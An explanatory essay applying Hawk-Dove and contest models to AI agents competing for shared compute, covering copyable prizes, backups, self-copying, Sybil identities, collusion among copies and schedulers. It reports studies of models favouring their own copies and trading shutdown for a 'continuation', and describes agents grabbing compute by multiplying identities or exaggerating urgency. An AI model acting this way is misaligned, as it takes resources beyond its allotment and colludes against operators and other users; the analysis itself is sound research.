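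This equilibrium is also fragile when the parties differ in wealth because, as Maynard Smith and Parker found, a visible difference usually settles a contest. If richer parties begin to play Hawk slightly more often, the population drifts towards "the richer takes it", and if slightly less often, towards "the poorer takes it".

### When the opportunity is worth more than the loss

Gibaud and Weibull assume that v is below c, but their payoffs also determine what happens above it. Two equally rich parties now gain from a fight on average, so both play Hawk. The richer of two unequal parties always plays Hawk too. The poorer one joins the fight as long as its odds of winning are better than c/v, which means that the gap is smaller than

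(1/λ) ln(v/c).

If the gap is larger, the poorer party yields. With v = 8 and c = 4, an agent 5 units behind gains 0.5 on average from fighting, while one 10 units behind would lose 0.8.

The table gives the critical gap for λ = 0.1 and c = 4. The last column is illustrative and assumes that the gaps between randomly paired parties follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 units, in which small gaps are the most common.

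| Opportunity value v | Gap beyond which the richer takes all | What happens at smaller gaps | Encounters with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | Three equilibria, one with some sharing | 50% |
| 2 | 6.9 | Three equilibria, one with some sharing | 71% |
| 3 | 2.9 | Three equilibria, one with some sharing | 87% |
| 4 | 0 | Any difference in wealth decides | 100% |
| 6 | 4.1 | Both fight | 82% |
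| 8 | 6.9 | Both fight | 71% |

As v rises towards c, encounters in which sharing is possible become rarer and finally disappear, and the poorer party defers to the richer one instead. Fights return only when v exceeds c, first between parties of nearly equal wealth and then across wider gaps. In the illustration, 29% of encounters end in a fight at v = 8, and half do at v = 16.

The results differ most from the baseline model at v = c. In the baseline, equally matched parties fought in every encounter at this point, and average wealth fell to zero. When wealth is visible and decides fights, hardly anyone fights, and average wealth is 40 with δ = 0.1. The dip in wealth that Gibaud and Weibull connect with the resource curse therefore depends on the parties being unable to tell who would win. The drawback of avoiding the dip this way is that the poorer party gets nothing from any encounter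 in which it yields.

Abundance can also mean that everyone starts with more wealth. If everyone's wealth doubles, every gap in wealth doubles too, but the critical gap stays the same. At v = 2, the share of encounters in which the gap exceeds the critical gap would rise from 71% to 84%, so making everyone richer leads to more deference even if no opportunity becomes more valuable. This result depends on the difference form. In the ratio form, the poorer party yields when the richer has more than (c/v)<sup>1/m</sup> times its wealth, or more than twice its wealth for m = 1, v = 2 and c = 4. Doubling everyone's wealth does not change these ratios, so it does not increase deference.

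### The simulation

Gibaud and Weibull simulated about 2,000 individuals with v = 2, c = 4 and δ = 0.1, once with λ = 0 and once with λ = 1. At λ = 1 the critical gap is 0.7 units. Wealth comes in whole units, so any difference in wealth exceeds this gap and the richer party takes everything. Only parties with identical wealth choose at random.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth | 10.2 | 16.6 |
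| Median wealth | 6 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| Standard deviation divided by average | 1.35 | 1.02 |

Average wealth rises because unequal parties no longer fight. Gibaud and Weibull write that inequality also rises, which is true if it is measured by the standard deviation (how far individuals typically are from the average). As a share of average wealth, however, the reported standard deviation falls by a quarter, and median wealth doubles.

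These figures are hard to reconcile with the rules of the model. If the richer party always takes the opportunity, almost no encounter destroys anything. Average wealth should then be close to v/δ, or 20, rather than 16.6. The rest of the distribution follows from how fast people gain. Someone who is richer than a share F of the population wins that share of encounters. With two encounters per unit of time, this person gains 2vF, or 4F. In the long run, the number of people who rise past any given level of wealth must equal the number above it who lose everything:

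4F × F′ = δ(1 − F),

where F′ is the density of people at that level. The solution is w = 40(−F − ln(1 − F)). It gives a median of about 8 and a standard deviation of about 30, which is one and a half times the average. The calculation leaves out ties and lucky streaks, but these are too small to close the difference. On these rules, average wealth doubles compared with the baseline while the median hardly moves, and relative inequality rises. The gain in average wealth is therefore on firmer ground than the apparent fall in relative inequality.

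The same calculation illustrates Gibaud and Weibull's observation that someone who is already rich finds it easier to become richer. A person at the 90th percentile gains 3.6 per unit of time and a person at the 10th percentile gains 0.4, whereas everyone in the baseline gains 1 on average. Three quarters of the population gain faster than they would in the baseline, because little is wasted. Only the richer half does better than it would in a population that always shares, where everyone gains 2.

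### Can the parties see each other's wealth?

Gibaud and Weibull name three possibilities: each party knows only its own wealth, each also knows the other's, or each receives an imprecise signal of the other's. They work out only the second case.

Knowing one's own wealth is already enough to prevent many fights. Suppose λ is so high that the richer party always wins, and each party knows its own rank in the population but nothing about its opponent. One equilibrium is that only the richest part of the population, a share h, plays Hawk. For someone exactly at the cutoff, Hawk gains an extra v/2 against each Dove but loses c against each Hawk, because every other Hawk is richer. The two balance when

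(1 − h)v/2 = hc, which gives h = v/(2c + v).

With v = 2 and c = 4, a fifth of the population plays Hawk and 4% of encounters are fights, compared with 25% in the baseline. At v = 4, 33% play Hawk and 11% of encounters are fights, whereas everyone would fight in the baseline. The cooperation rate still falls as v rises, but it doesn't reach zero. The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, in a 2005 paper that Gibaud and Weibull cite, likewise concluded that animals fight less if they know their own fighting ability.

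If the parties know neither their own standing nor their opponent's, they can only assume an even chance of winning, so they play Hawk as often as in the baseline. The fights destroy just as much, since total wealth doesn't depend on who loses, but the richer parties now win most of them. AI agents that start jobs from separate containers could be in this position if the server gives some of them priority without telling them. They would then have the inequality that comes with deference as well as the waste that comes with fighting.

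Agents could tell each other how rich they are, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe this problem in negotiations between countries. Each side wants to appear tougher than it is to get better terms, so neither can believe the other's claims. Some researchers they cite explain wars as a destructive way to prove one's strength. Gibaud and Weibull point out that animals bluff too, as when gorillas beat their chests and frogs inflate their cheeks. An official record of each agent's quota would be harder to fake than a message from the agent.

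More information can also intensify a conflict. In a model by Karl Wärneryd that Garfinkel and Skaperdas mention, two parties can fight harder when both know what the prize is worth than when only one does.

### Does equality promote peace?

In the extended Hawk-Dove game, a wide wealth gap prevents fights. *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, two parties want an indivisible prize worth V. They can agree to toss a fair coin for it. If either refuses, both choose how much effort to spend, and their chances of winning follow the ratio form with m = 1, except that each unit of the stronger side's effort counts for more.

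If one side is *a* times as strong as the other, both spend the same amount in equilibrium, and the stronger side wins with probability *a*/(1 + *a*). Its average payoff is V(*a*/(1 + *a*))², while the coin toss is worth V/2. The stronger side therefore accepts the coin toss only if *a*/(1 + *a*) is at most 1/√2, so *a* can be at most about 2.4. The weaker side always prefers the coin toss. V, the value of the prize, cancels out of these comparisons, so in this model abundance does not affect whether the parties settle.

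Kimbrough and colleagues tested this with 180 people who competed in pairs for a prize of 100 over 30 rounds. They changed partners and roles halfway through.

| | Strengths 3 to 2 | Strengths 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted payoffs from a contest | 36 and 16 | 64 and 4 |
| Predicted share of rounds with a contest | 0% | 100% |
| Actual share of rounds with a contest | 40% | 63% |
| Value left after spending, no coin available | 44.9 | 54.8 |
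| Value left after spending, coin available | 75.8 | 76.1 |

More equal pairs settled more often, as predicted, though the effect was much weaker than in the model. When a contest occurred, the stronger player had usually refused the coin flip. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that stronger players often chose wrongly because they had little at stake. In the model, the right choice was worth only 14 more to them than the wrong one. Mistakes could also move each result in only one direction, since the predictions were 0% and 100%.

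In both models, a much stronger party has no reason to share on equal terms. The weaker party then yields in Hawk-Dove, so the prize changes hands without waste, but keeps competing in the ratio form. The experiment offers some support for each. Without a coin, unequal pairs wasted less than more equal ones, just as visible gaps reduce damage in Hawk-Dove. The more equal pairs gained more from having a coin.

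Kimbrough and colleagues also note that a biased coin could satisfy both sides. At strengths of 4 to 1, both sides do better than in the predicted contest with any coin that gives the stronger side between 64% and 96% of the prize on average. If AI agents have very different budgets, a lottery weighted by budget may therefore work where an equal one would not. This would avoid the waste of a contest but keep most of the inequality. The result assumes that the loser accepts the outcome of the toss, which the experiment enforced.

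### When total wealth is fixed

Many simple models of inequality assume that total wealth is conserved, so one party's gain is always another's loss. *The Impact of Randomness on the Distribution of Wealth* (2017) reports that under that assumption, even fair games of chance can concentrate wealth in the hands of a single player. In the best-known example, the yard-sale model, two parties meet and toss a fair coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth.

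Suppose two agents have 50 and 150 units of compute credit and repeatedly bet 20% of the poorer agent's credit on a fair coin toss. A win multiplies the poorer agent's credit by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each leaves it with 96% of what it had. If wins and losses alternate for 20 rounds, it ends up with 33 units. Its average credit across all possible sequences of tosses stays at 50, but only because a few long winning streaks offset many slow declines. The gap can therefore grow even when neither agent has an advantage. If wealth also improved the odds of winning, the poorer agent would decline even faster.

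Gibaud and Weibull's result does not require total wealth to stay fixed. Each opportunity brings in new wealth, and a party that yields keeps what it has. The prize is also the same size however rich the winner is. Suppose nobody ever lost wealth and the richer party took every opportunity. Ranks would never change, but in a large population the richest person would win every encounter and the average person would win half, so the richest would gain only twice as fast as the average. The richest tenth would end up with 19% of all wealth.

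Among ten agents, the richest would receive 20% of the new wealth. With only two agents, the richer one takes every opportunity, and its share of total wealth approaches 100%, as in the yard-sale model. Lock-in is therefore a far greater risk for a pair of agents on one server than for a large population whose members keep meeting different rivals.

Losses from outside the game make wealth more unequal but less permanent. In the earlier calculation with δ = 0.1, the richest tenth hold 47% of wealth, because people who lose everything start again at the bottom, where they seldom win. But the rich can lose everything too, so a fortune lasts only ten units of time on average. Compute credits that expire would similarly limit an agent's advantage.

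#### Fights that transfer wealth

Whether fights themselves conserve wealth matters more for cooperation. Suppose the winner of a Hawk-Dove fight gets the c that the loser loses, as well as v. Two equally rich Hawks then gain v/2 each on average, the same as two Doves, and Hawk still does better than Dove against a Dove. Equally rich parties therefore always play Hawk, however small v is. The poorer of two unequal parties yields only if the wealth gap exceeds (1/λ) ln((v + c)/c), which is 4.1 for λ = 0.1, v = 2 and c = 4.

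The sequence from sharing to deference to fighting then disappears. Near-equals never share, and the range of gaps at which they fight widens steadily as v rises. But the fights destroy nothing, so a cooperation rate of zero does not reduce average wealth. For AI agents, this would describe a contest over transferable credits.

de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, study a population in which fights only transfer wealth. Its 10,000 players stand on a grid and interact with their four neighbours. Two cooperators each gain one unit. A defector who meets a cooperator gains more than one and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Fighters draw whomever they meet into a contest, in which both sides stake part of their wealth and the winner takes both stakes. The chances follow the ratio form, so a player who can stake more is more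 likely to win. Everyone loses 10% of their wealth per round and tends to copy neighbours who are richer.

All new wealth in this model depends on cooperators. If everyone cooperates, wealth settles at 36 units per player. If nobody does, it shrinks towards zero, because fighters and defectors compete for a stock that no one replenishes. With no cooperators and no 10% loss, the original total circulates, as in a model that conserves wealth.

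Fighters nevertheless help cooperators. When players stake enough in contests, cooperators survive alongside fighters at levels of temptation where defectors would otherwise take over. de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues attribute this to fighters coming between cooperators and defectors, which delays the defectors' dominance. If fights destroyed part of the stakes, fighters would be a greater burden and might help cooperators less.

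#### Fights that destroy wealth

*Endogenous wealth cycles from common destruction, production, and delayed relationship repair* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 agents who each receive 1.5 units of wealth per round. When two agents meet peacefully, they play the yard-sale game for 15% of the poorer one's wealth, but if they clash, both lose that amount. Each pair has a level of hostility that rises after a clash and with the wealth gap between them. Hostility fades faster if clashes were common across the population 1,400 rounds earlier, as though institutions took that long to respond.

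The result is a repeating cycle of about 4,000 rounds. Total wealth falls from about 8,000 units to 1,800 as clashes spread, then recovers once hostility fades. Without the delay there are no large cycles, and with a delay of 1,200 rounds the cycles die down.

Inequality falls and rises with wealth. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and near 1 when one agent has almost everything, drops from 0.53 to 0.35 as wealth collapses and returns to 0.53 in the recovery. Destruction comes with greater equality mainly because each agent produces the same 1.5 units, which make a larger difference when everyone has little. When Zhang and colleagues switched production off, destruction slightly increased inequality.

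The greater equality does not make the poor better off. Zhang and colleagues followed the poorer half of the agents from one point in the simulation. Over 4,000 rounds, their combined wealth rose from about 1,040 to 3,690 units. In a copy of the simulation without destruction, it reached about 340,000. Judged by relative inequality alone, the simulation with destruction would look better, even though it left these agents with roughly one percent as much wealth.

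Nobody wins a clash in this model, so it provides no evidence about what happens when richer agents are more likely to win. It does show that a population can alternate between peace and conflict while production stays the same, so a fall in cooperation after a period of growth need not be permanent.

### When a long future favours fighting

Garfinkel and Skaperdas accept that the prospect of meeting again can support cooperation when the parties' strength stays the same. But they argue that a longer future can weaken cooperation if a victory today makes the winner stronger tomorrow.

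The example has two periods. In each, two equal sides arm themselves and then either divide a resource peacefully or go to war over it. War leaves only a share φ of the resource, now and later, which the winner takes while the loser drops out. The sides cannot make a binding agreement to disarm.

Suppose the resource is worth 100 in each period, the decisiveness m is 1, and war destroys 10%. If there were only one period, both sides would settle to avoid this loss. With two periods, a side that settles in the first can expect 50 in each, but will have to spend 22.5 on arms in the second, leaving it with 77.5. War gives it an even chance of 180, which is worth 90. Both sides arm equally in the first period either way, so that spending doesn't affect the comparison. War is worth more because it removes the need to arm against the same rival again.

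Let β be the weight the parties give to the second period, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if it matters as much as the first. War is then better for both when

φ > (1 + β)/(1 + β + βm/2).

With m = 1, parties who ignore the future never choose war. Parties choose it when it destroys less than 14% of the resource if β is 0.5, and less than 20% if β is 1. A more decisive contest also makes war more attractive, because it forces the parties to spend more on arms in peacetime.

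The condition does not depend on the resource's value, so equal growth in both periods has no effect, but growth from one period to the next does. If tomorrow's resource is g times as large as today's, the same payoffs give the same condition with βg replacing β. Parties who expect the resource to grow therefore behave like parties who care more about the future. With β = 1 and m = 1, if the resource is about to triple, war is worthwhile even if it destroys up to 27%.

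Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that the loser disappears, although they say that a severely weakened loser would be enough. A similar effect can arise in Hawk-Dove if the same two parties keep meeting and wealth decides their fights. Suppose they are equally rich, and each unit of lead over the other is worth s in later encounters. A party that yields to a Hawk gives its rival a lead of v, which will cost it sv later. A fight is equally likely to put either side ahead, so on average it changes neither side's prospects. Fighting back is therefore better than yielding when

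(v − c)/2 > −sv, which means v(1 + 2s) > c.

With c = 4 and s = 0, equals always fight only if v is above 4. If each unit of lead is worth half a unit later, they always fight whenever v is above 2. In a large population of strangers, this extra reason to fight largely disappears, because a lead over one opponent matters little in the next encounter. The later value of wealth then raises the stakes of winning and losing in similar proportion, so the ratio of v to c stays roughly the same.

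An AI agent's incentive to fight depends heavily on what it keeps after an encounter. If winning processor time also raises an agent's priority or quota, yielding leaves an agent weaker the next time it meets the same rival, and agents with long-running goals have the most to lose by yielding. If every task starts with the same quota and priority, s is zero, and a long future gives the agent no additional reason to fight.

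## When prizes and agents can be copied

In the contests so far, only one side could take the whole opportunity, and each agent was a single contender. Software weakens both assumptions. If two agents on the shared server need the same cleaned-up dataset, one can produce it during the free hour and give the other a copy. An agent can also restore saved work after a crash, and it can run as one process or as a hundred. Copying therefore affects the prize, how much the loser loses, the odds of winning and the number of rivals, and some of these effects make fighting more likely.

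### Prizes that both sides can have

Suppose a free slot on the processor is worth 2 to each agent, with 1 coming from the dataset and 1 from time left over for the winner's own job. If the server stores the dataset where both agents can read it, they have only the leftover time to fight over.

Let q be the share of the opportunity's value v that each party receives as a copy, however the two play. Each gets qv from every encounter, so this part doesn't affect the choice between Hawk and Dove. The rest is a Hawk-Dove game over (1 − q)v, so copying lowers the Hawk rate from v/c to (1 − q)v/c.

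With v = 2, c = 4 and q = 0.5, the Hawk rate drops from 50% to 25%. If δ is 0.1, long-run average wealth rises from 10 to 27.5. The copied half of the prize accounts for 20 of the 27.5, since both parties collect it in every encounter.

Copying reduces fighting less if whoever takes the opportunity can refuse to share the dataset. Let e be the fraction of v that each party gets when both have a copy. Two Doves then get ev each, while a Hawk that meets a Dove still gets v and leaves the Dove with nothing. When v is below c, the two moves are equally good if

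(1 − x)(1 − e)v = x(c − v)/2, which gives x = 2(1 − e)v/(c + (1 − 2e)v).

| Prize | Fraction e that each gets if both have it | Hawk rate (v = 2, c = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset that is as useful to two agents as to one | 1 | 0% |
| The dataset plus the leftover time | 0.75 | 33% |
| Processor time that the agents split | 0.5 | 50% |
| A trading method that earns less in total once two agents use it | 0.25 | 60% |
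| A secret that is worthless once two agents know it | 0 | 67% |

In the second row, the Hawk rate is 33%, compared with 25% under automatic copying, because an agent that yields now also loses the dataset. The difference is larger when v exceeds c. With v = 6 and q = 0.5, automatic copying lowers the Hawk rate to 75%, but everyone plays Hawk if the winner can refuse to share.

The prizes in the last two rows are valuable because they are exclusive. They are easy to copy, but agents fight over them more than over processor time because sharing them destroys part of their value. Copying the means of winning a prize also doesn't copy the prize. For example, two of the trading bots described earlier could run identical code, but only one could profit from a given price gap.

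### Backups and the cost of losing

A backup is also a copy, but it protects the loser of a fight instead of enlarging the prize.

*Derivation.* If backups restore a share r of what the loser would otherwise lose, the cost of losing falls to (1 − r)c. Together with a copyable prize, this gives a Hawk rate of

(1 − q)v/((1 − r)c),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. When v is below c, this is lower than the original v/c only if q is greater than r. Copying therefore favours cooperation only if it makes a larger share of the prize available to both sides than it restores of the loser's loss.

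With v = 2 and c = 4 again and nothing copyable, half of all moves are Hawk and average wealth is 10. If everyone makes backups that restore half of any loss, the net loss from a defeat falls to 2, the same as v, so everyone plays Hawk. Each encounter then brings in 2 and destroys 2, and average wealth falls to zero. Gibaud and Weibull warned about this effect in the case of insurance.

| Copyable share q | Restored share r | Hawk rate | Long-run average wealth |
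|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 100% | 10 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 100% | 16 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 75% | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25 |

With q = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the agents cooperate less than they would without copying but are still richer, because both collect the copied quarter of the prize.

Backups alone make the population richer only if they restore more than 1 − (v/c)² of the loss. Below that level, the additional fights destroy more than the backups save. The threshold is 75% in this example and 94% if v is a quarter of c, so backups have to restore nearly all of the loss where fights used to be rare.

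Each agent still has a reason to make backups. If the others play Hawk half the time and only one agent has backups, it can play Hawk every time and gain an average of 1 per encounter, twice as much as before. Once everyone has backups, the average gain is zero, but an agent that stopped making them would do no better.

Agents can also back themselves up. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considers "uploads", software models of individual human brains. An upload that loses its body and brain could restart from its latest backup and lose only its experiences since then. As noted earlier, whether animals fight to the death depends partly on how much future they would lose, and an agent with a recent backup would lose very little.

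Backups can't restore everything an agent loses in a fight. If the fight makes it miss a deadline, its saved files don't bring back the time. An operator can also impose a loss, for example by barring agents that crash other jobs, and this keeps c high however good the backups are.

### Splitting and merging

An agent that can copy itself can also enter a contest under several names. Two copies could each request the free processor, with half of the original's budget behind each request. Whether this improves the agent's chance of winning depends on the contest success function. Hirshleifer gives versions of both forms of this function for any number of contestants, in which each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total weight.

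*Derivation for the ratio form.* A contestant that makes an effort of C has a weight of C<sup>m</sup>. If it divides this effort equally among n copies, their combined weight is

n(C/n)<sup>m</sup> = n<sup>1 − m</sup>C<sup>m</sup>.

Splitting multiplies the agent's weight by n<sup>1 − m</sup>, so the agent gains by splitting if m is below 1. Splitting makes no difference if m is exactly 1, and agents gain by merging if m is above 1.

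*Derivation for the difference form.* A contestant with wealth w has a weight of exp(λw), while two copies with half the wealth each have a combined weight of 2exp(λw/2). The second is larger only if

w < 2 ln 2/λ, or about 1.39/λ.

With λ = 0.1, an agent gains by splitting in two if it owns less than 13.9 units. Richer agents lose by splitting in two, but they can gain by splitting into many more copies, because even a copy with no wealth has a weight of 1. An agent with 40 units would need at least 51 copies to gain.

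The table shows an agent's chance of winning against a single rival that has the same total resources and doesn't split.

| Contest | One agent | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 0.5 | 50% | 59% | 76% | 91% |
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ratio form, m = 2 | 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| Difference form, λ = 0.1, wealth of 10 | 50% | 55% | 80% | 97% |
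| Difference form, λ = 0.1, wealth of 40 | 50% | 21% | 21% | 66% |

These figures leave out the cost of extra copies. If every losing copy forfeited c, splitting would also multiply the losses.

Poorer contenders tend to catch up with richer ones when m is at most 1. But in that range a rich agent can split itself into many poor copies without lowering its chances, and when m is below 1 it gains by doing so. How much wealth helps an agent win then depends on whether the contest treats its copies as one party or as many.

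#### The proportional rule

The reward in Bitcoin, a digital currency, follows the ratio form with m = 1. Miners, who own the computers that maintain Bitcoin's ledger, compete to solve a puzzle by random guessing. The first to solve it takes the reward, so each miner's expected reward is proportional to its share of the computing power.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) prove in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* that dividing the reward in proportion to computing power (m = 1) is the only rule that meets five conditions when miners care only about their average reward. The rule never charges miners, always pays out the full reward, and treats miners with equal computing power equally. No miner gains by splitting its power among several accounts, and miners can't all gain by pooling their power and sharing the proceeds in proportion to it. A rule based on the square root of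 computing power (m = 0.5) would encourage splitting, and one based on its square (m = 2) would encourage merging.

In practice, many Bitcoin miners do form pools. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to risk, since a small miner working alone might wait decades for its first reward. They prove that if miners dislike risk, no rule that awards the reward by chance can discourage both splitting and pooling. Dividing each reward among the miners in proportion to their computing power solves the problem. Similarly, agents that share a processor could each get a fraction of the hour instead of a chance at all of it, but this doesn't help a job that needs the full hour.

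### When identities are cheap

If a server gives every entrant an equal chance, decisiveness is zero and an agent's chance depends only on how many copies it enters. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) analyses this case. A player with x identities gets x/(x + y) of a reward, where y is the number of identities that belong to others, and pays a fixed price for each of its own. With a reward of 10, a price of 0.1 and three other identities, a player nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. By the same formula, it does best with 14 identities, which net it 6.8.

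The other players have the same incentive. If two players both choose how many identities to create, each creates 25 and spends 2.5 on them, a quarter of the reward. This is again the ratio form with m = 1, where effort is the number of identities, so the two players together waste half of the reward at any price above zero. If identities were free, players would create them without limit and the game would have no equilibrium.

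Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. One defence is to require something costly for each identity, such as a phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show that this defence gets weaker as more identities can share the same item. Suppose a phone number costs $1 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents to set up. Twenty accounts would cost $22 with a separate number for each, but only $6 with four shared numbers. Using published prices for phone verification, they found that estimates based on one number per account overstate the real cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

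Easily created identities help their owner only if influence depends on the number of identities. If an operator divides processor time in proportion to budget, a hundred agents with one unit each together get as much as one agent with a hundred units. The ratio form with m = 1 has this property, and *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) uses it to design a contest in which a supplier earns no more from several bids than from one.

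Agents make the problem more pressing because, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out, software can also create and coordinate the identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). That is almost 90 agents per person. These figures don't show how many of those people had bad intentions, but a rule that gave each agent an equal share would have favoured whoever created the most agents.

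### Why abundant compute may not last

Copies cost little to make but need compute to run. Hanson argued that uploads would multiply until each earned barely enough to keep going. In his example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer will copy herself if the copy can earn enough for a life worth living. As long as wages are above this minimum, she makes more copies, and their competition lowers wages. A few uploads who reason this way are enough, since their copies can fill the profession. Total wealth grows, but the number of copies grows faster, so wealth per copy falls. Hanson later told Gizmodo that wages would fall to roughly the cost of running a copy plus its share of the cost of training.

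*Derivation.* The same logic applies to AI agents if another copy is worth running as long as every copy still gets at least u units of compute. If R units are available, the number of copies grows to R/u. Doubling R therefore doubles the number of copies and leaves each with only u units.

Copying agents would increase demand for compute, so a larger supply relative to demand, which can reduce fighting, would be temporary. The copies would also have little more compute than they need to survive. In Grossman and Mendoza's model, parties that act to survive fight hardest when they are close to that minimum.

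An important objection is that owners can limit copying. Hanson himself expected that some families of copies would decide centrally how many to make, to keep prices up. Suppose N copies of an agent do the same kind of work and each earns 10 − N/10 dollars an hour, while the compute for each costs $2 an hour. If anyone can start a copy, the number rises to 80, where each earns just enough to cover its compute. A single owner would stop at 40, because another copy would reduce the others' earnings by more than it earned after paying for its compute. Two competing owners would run about 53 copies in total, and ten would run about 73. A single owner could therefore plausibly limit copying, but this restraint weakens quickly as the number of owners grows.

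Another objection, raised on the economics site Econlib in a critique of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, is that employers would probably copy mostly people who are content to serve them. Developers have even more influence over an AI agent's aims. If the agent's copies don't want to multiply, their number depends on what their owners want, although competition between owners could still drive it up.

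Compute might also grow faster than the number of copies, or become more productive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes similar opposing effects on human wages. AI workers may be easier to accumulate than physical capital, which would make capital scarce and push wages down, but better technology could offset this by making labour more productive. In the long run, Epoch AI expects progress to slow and resources such as land and energy to become the main constraints. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger for the distant future than for the next few years.

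### Do copies cooperate with each other?

Copies of an agent that belong to a single owner need not compete with each other if the owner coordinates them. Copies might also cooperate without a coordinator, because each can expect the others to make the same choice.

*Derivation.* Suppose two copies must play Hawk with the same probability x. They fight with probability x². The pair gains v between them in any case and loses c if they fight, so each copy expects

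v/2 − x²c/2.

The best choice is x = 0, so both play Dove. This is true for any v, even one so large that strangers would always fight.

The result depends on whether a copy should treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Under evidential decision theory, it should. If a copy's playing Dove indicates that the other will probably play Dove too, that is a reason to play Dove. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so Hawk is still better against a Dove.

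Identical choices also hurt the copies when only one of them can use the prize. Suppose a job needs the full hour and the copies can't toss a coin to decide who gets it, so two Doves gain nothing. With v = 1 and c = 2, the copies do best if each plays Hawk with probability one third, which gains each a sixth of an hour on average. If they took turns, each would average half an hour. The models that deadlocked over forks in the experiment described earlier had a similar problem, since they tended to reach for the same side at the same time.

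#### Partial similarity

Most agents that run the same model are similar but not identical. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, model this similarity with a number b. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that the other agent will make the same change with probability b. The result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium at b = 0 and the best strategy that both agents can share at b = 1.

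*Derivation.* Their definition can be applied to Hawk-Dove. If an agent plays Hawk slightly more often, it gains (v − xc)/2 per unit of additional probability. If the other agent makes the same change, the first loses (v + xc)/2. The gain and the expected loss balance when

(v − xc)/2 = b(v + xc)/2, which gives x = (1 − b)v/((1 + b)c).

The same formula applies to two other reasons for cooperating. First, an agent may care about the other agent's gains, and b is then the weight it gives them relative to its own. Second, agents may have a common owner. If each owner sets one Hawk rate for all its copies, b is the share of a copy's encounters that are with copies of the same owner. With ten equally large owners and random encounters, b is 0.1.

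| b | Example | Hawk rate, v = 2, c = 4 | Hawk rate, v = 8, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated strangers | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | Ten equal owners | 41% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Two equal owners | 17% | 67% |
| 1 | Exact copies, or a single owner | 0% | 0% |

Unless b is 1, more valuable opportunities still lead to more fighting.

#### Same weights, different goals

The three reasons can produce the same Hawk rate, so how often copies cooperate doesn't show why they do. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) makes this point about AI agents in general and explains that the reason matters when the agents' rewards conflict. An agent that helps a copy out of concern for its group should then keep helping, while one that helps only because copies usually share its goals should stop.

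Two agents with the same weights often have different goals because different users instruct them. On the shared server, an hour of compute for the agent that trains a model doesn't help the one that processes images. If both worked for someone who cared only about the total amount of work done, it wouldn't matter which agent got the hour, and neither would gain from fighting over it.

Having the same weights doesn't guarantee that agents' choices are linked either. According to Kundu and colleagues, exact copies would also need the same numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Hanson noted that even exact copies diverge as they have different experiences, and he expected some families of copies to be loyal and others to fight constantly. Models usually generate text partly at random, so two identical agents with identical prompts can make different decisions.

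An agent's belief about the link may matter more than the link itself. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their opponent's reasoning was to their own in a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, but GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the similarity score supposedly came from random coin tosses. If an agent believes such a score, it could share with a rival that is about to play Hawk.

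Perrault and Wilder tested models in a simulation where each agent spends credits on compute and shuts down if it runs out. They described another agent, with the same weights and history, either as the model's "continuation" or as its "fork". GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Claude Fable 5.1 was highly cooperative towards almost every agent, including those with different weights. Perrault and Wilder caution that small changes in the task's framing could change the models' behaviour considerably.

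## Fighting, queueing and bidding: how shared compute is allocated

Agents can fight over a processor only if the machine allows one of them to take it from another. Most operators of shared computers prevent this with a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs next. Miller and Drexler pointed out in *Markets and Computation* (1988) that a computer system can make a rule impossible to break, whereas a human legal system can only punish people who break it. Where a scheduler controls the processor, an agent that wants more than its share has to get it another way, such as by sending more requests, exaggerating the urgency of its job, or paying.

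### What an agent can take

The table compares common ways of allocating compute, assuming that each works as intended.

| Method | Can an agent take compute from another? | What would it lose by trying? | Do richer users get more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheduler | Yes, if it has permission to stop other programs | Its own job, if the other agent fights back | Only if money buys permissions or faster requests |
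| First-come queue | No, but it can join early or several times | Almost nothing | No |
| Fixed quota | No | Nothing, because the system refuses the request | Only if quotas are for sale |
| Priority classes | Yes, from a lower class | Nothing | Yes, if priority is for sale |
| Token budget | Only if several agents share one budget | Part of its own budget | Yes |
| Paid capacity | No, but it can outbid others | The price it pays | Usually |

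A first-come queue guarantees that every job eventually runs, but it can't prioritize jobs by importance, as *Incentive Engineering*, a companion paper by Drexler and Miller, points out. Money doesn't help an agent in such a queue, but extra copies do, since each copy can join separately. An operator can prevent this by limiting the number of jobs per user instead of per agent.

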